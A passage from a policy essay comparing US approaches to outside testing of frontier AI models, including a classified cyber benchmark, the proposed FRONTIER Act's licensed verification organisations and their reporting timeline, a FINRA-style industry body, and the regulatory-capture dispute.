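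This is the only regime that relies on a single common test with a threshold. Thirty days is generous compared with the four AISI had with GPT-6.2 Astra. Classifying the benchmark protects its questions, but it also prevents independent scientists from checking whether it measures the right abilities and customers from learning how a model scored. The benchmark covers only cyber abilities, so a model could pass and still help someone make a biological weapon.

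The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch an error. It suggests bringing in federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and don't depend on developers' money. That would be an improvement, but the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the centres, so they would be more independent of AI companies than of the government. The Federation also wants the government to publish criteria for trusted partners, because outsiders can't currently tell why one company gets early access and another doesn't.

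By June 2026 the government's CAISI, the predecessor of CAISSI, also had agreements to test models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI before release. These agreements are voluntary, as is participation under the order.

The government can still restrict a model. On June 12 it issued an export control directive that blocked non-US citizens from using Mythos and Fable. An export ban is a crude response to a safety problem because it sorts users by citizenship rather than by what they are likely to do with the model. A testing law could at least tie the restriction to a test result and specify what the developer must do to have it lifted.

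### The FRONTIER Act

Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on July 23, 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred it to two committees the same day, and it had moved no further by early September.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require large developers to have a yearly outside compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. The very largest would also have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a federally licensed private body, to judge whether their safeguards are adequate, not just whether they follow their own rules. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines a large developer as one that, over three years, has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a very large developer, the three-year figures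 are $5 billion and $10 billion.

An IVO would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems, including those for models that the company uses only internally. Each assessment would lead to a fixed exchange:

1. At least every six months, the IVO sends its report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the IVO in writing what it has done, or will do, about the recommended corrections.
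3. Within another seven days, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether that is enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the opinion and a summary to the Commerce Department and publishes a redacted copy of the report.

This would create much of the record that the Belfer Center's researchers couldn't find. The Commerce Department could review redactions that officials consider too broad and order new assessments to check whether corrections had worked. An evaluator could then challenge a developer's secrecy or corrections with a government office's support, which METR and AISI can't do today.

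The bill leaves the Commerce Department to write rules on when the developer must make the corrections. If an IVO decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days under a provisional order and 90 days under a final one, and could renew a final order on a fresh finding. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day. Most findings of concern would fall well short of "catastrophic", which means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

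The bill also doesn't require an outside test before each release. A developer could release two generations of models in the six months between reports; OpenAI released two this autumn in less than three months. The IVO would have to file an extra report within seven days of deciding that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, but the new model might already be public by then.

The assessments would also not start soon. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write its licensing rules, and developers would have a year to hire an IVO after the department first licensed one with room for new clients. If the bill became law in January 2027 and the department used all 180 days, the largest developers might not have to hire an IVO until the middle of 2028 or later.

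### Choosing the tests under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would leave the choice of benchmarks to independent verification organisations (IVOs). Each applicant for an IVO licence would propose its own benchmarks and methods and explain how it will keep them up to date. The Commerce Department would approve the plan if it considered every part adequate, and would have to revoke the licence if the methods became obsolete. If several IVOs used different tests, their evaluations would be less likely to all have the same blind spot than if one official examiner did them all.

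But developers could choose the IVO with the easiest tests. Regulators would also struggle to compare two developers whose IVOs used different methods. The department has to set minimum requirements for assessments, and it could use them to make every IVO run a small common set of tests as well as its own.

The benchmarks would be used to apply an unusual standard, under which a developer's safeguards are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the likelihood and size of each. For example, a model with a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage has an expected loss of $100 million a year, so it would easily pass if it brought $1 billion a year in benefits. However, the people who benefit may not be the ones who suffer the disaster, and nobody knows how to estimate a one in 1,000 chance with much confidence. An IVO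 would also have to judge a model's economic benefits, which safety testers are not trained to do.

IVOs would have mixed incentives to be careful. They would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless someone could prove wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. The German boiler associations, by contrast, inspected carefully because they paid for explosions. An IVO could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, but it could keep the licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer ignored. This would give IVOs a good reason to document the problems they find.

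Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the bill would stop states from imposing their own requirements for frontier AI transparency, auditing and incident reporting, and names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. This would spare companies from following several sets of rules. But Congress could weaken the bill before passing it. California and New York both removed requirements for outside checks before their bills became law. If Congress removed the IVOs and the audits but kept the ban on state rules, Illinois would lose its audit requirement without a comparable federal requirement to replace it.

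### Self-regulation

Industry has pushed back against this kind of oversight. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes a complaint about the "aggressive auditing regime" in a federal draft that also relied on licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs). The White House prefers to let the industry regulate itself.

Companies know their models best and can replace a test in weeks, which is a reasonable argument for letting them set their own testing rules. New York's RAISE Act, by contrast, takes effect a year and a half after the legislature passed it in June 2025. But companies can also loosen their own rules in weeks, and a July 2026 review found that some had loosened theirs.

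Demis Hassabis's proposal lies between self-policing and government testing. It is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes rules for American brokers, inspects them and can fine or expel them. Most firms that sell securities to the public must belong to FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves its rules. A similar body for AI could keep a hidden pool of tests and replace them regularly, which would address the lack of standard benchmarks better than any of the state laws do.

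A testing body modeled on FINRA would need the same legal backing. A broker that FINRA expels can no longer do most of its business, but an AI developer that left a voluntary body could keep releasing models. Without a government agency overseeing it, the body would also answer mainly to the companies it tests. Hassabis's comparison with FINRA is therefore a more persuasive argument for a law than against one.

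### The charge of regulatory capture

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside AI developers. Under the proposal, the government could block risky training, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Both of these measures would apply before release, so they would cover internal models that release-based rules miss.

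Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture". The term describes rules that benefit the companies they are supposed to restrain, for instance by adding costs that smaller rivals can't afford.

Sacks's charge is plausible in general, since Anthropic has admitted that difficult tests favour companies with more resources, but it fits this plan less well. A waiting period for much stronger models would mainly delay the leading developers, including Anthropic, and give the others time to catch up. The audits also look affordable for the companies in question. Brundage and colleagues estimate that their most limited kind of audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000. A company that only just qualified as large under the FRONTIER Act would have spent $1 billion on AI over three years, and a $600,000 audit each year would add about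 0.2% to that. A deeper audit costs several times more, but the bill reserves IVOs for companies that have spent at least $10 billion.

Companies could also capture the rules by weakening them, and there is better evidence of that. CSIS found that the strictest state bills failed, while milder ones that mirror what the industry already does became law. It reports that New York's third-party audit clause met fierce opposition, and that the audit clauses in both New York and California proved fragile when the industry objected. This suggests that large developers have had more success removing burdens from everyone than imposing them on rivals, though it doesn't prove that the companies were wrong about the audits.

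Civil-society groups worry that the resulting certificates will mean little. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that "third-party assessment" covers many related practices. A company could pass an Illinois audit and advertise itself as independently audited, and customers might reasonably assume that someone had tested its models. Requiring the company to state what the auditor did not examine would be a simple remedy.

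Exempting small companies could also exempt some developers of powerful models, because all the American thresholds for large developers depend partly on revenue. A laboratory that had spent $5 billion on a powerful model but sold nothing would not count as large in California, New York or Illinois, or under the FRONTIER Act, so it would avoid the audits and the duty to publish a safety framework. The Commerce Department couldn't correct this by lowering the FRONTIER Act's thresholds, because the bill allows it only to raise them.
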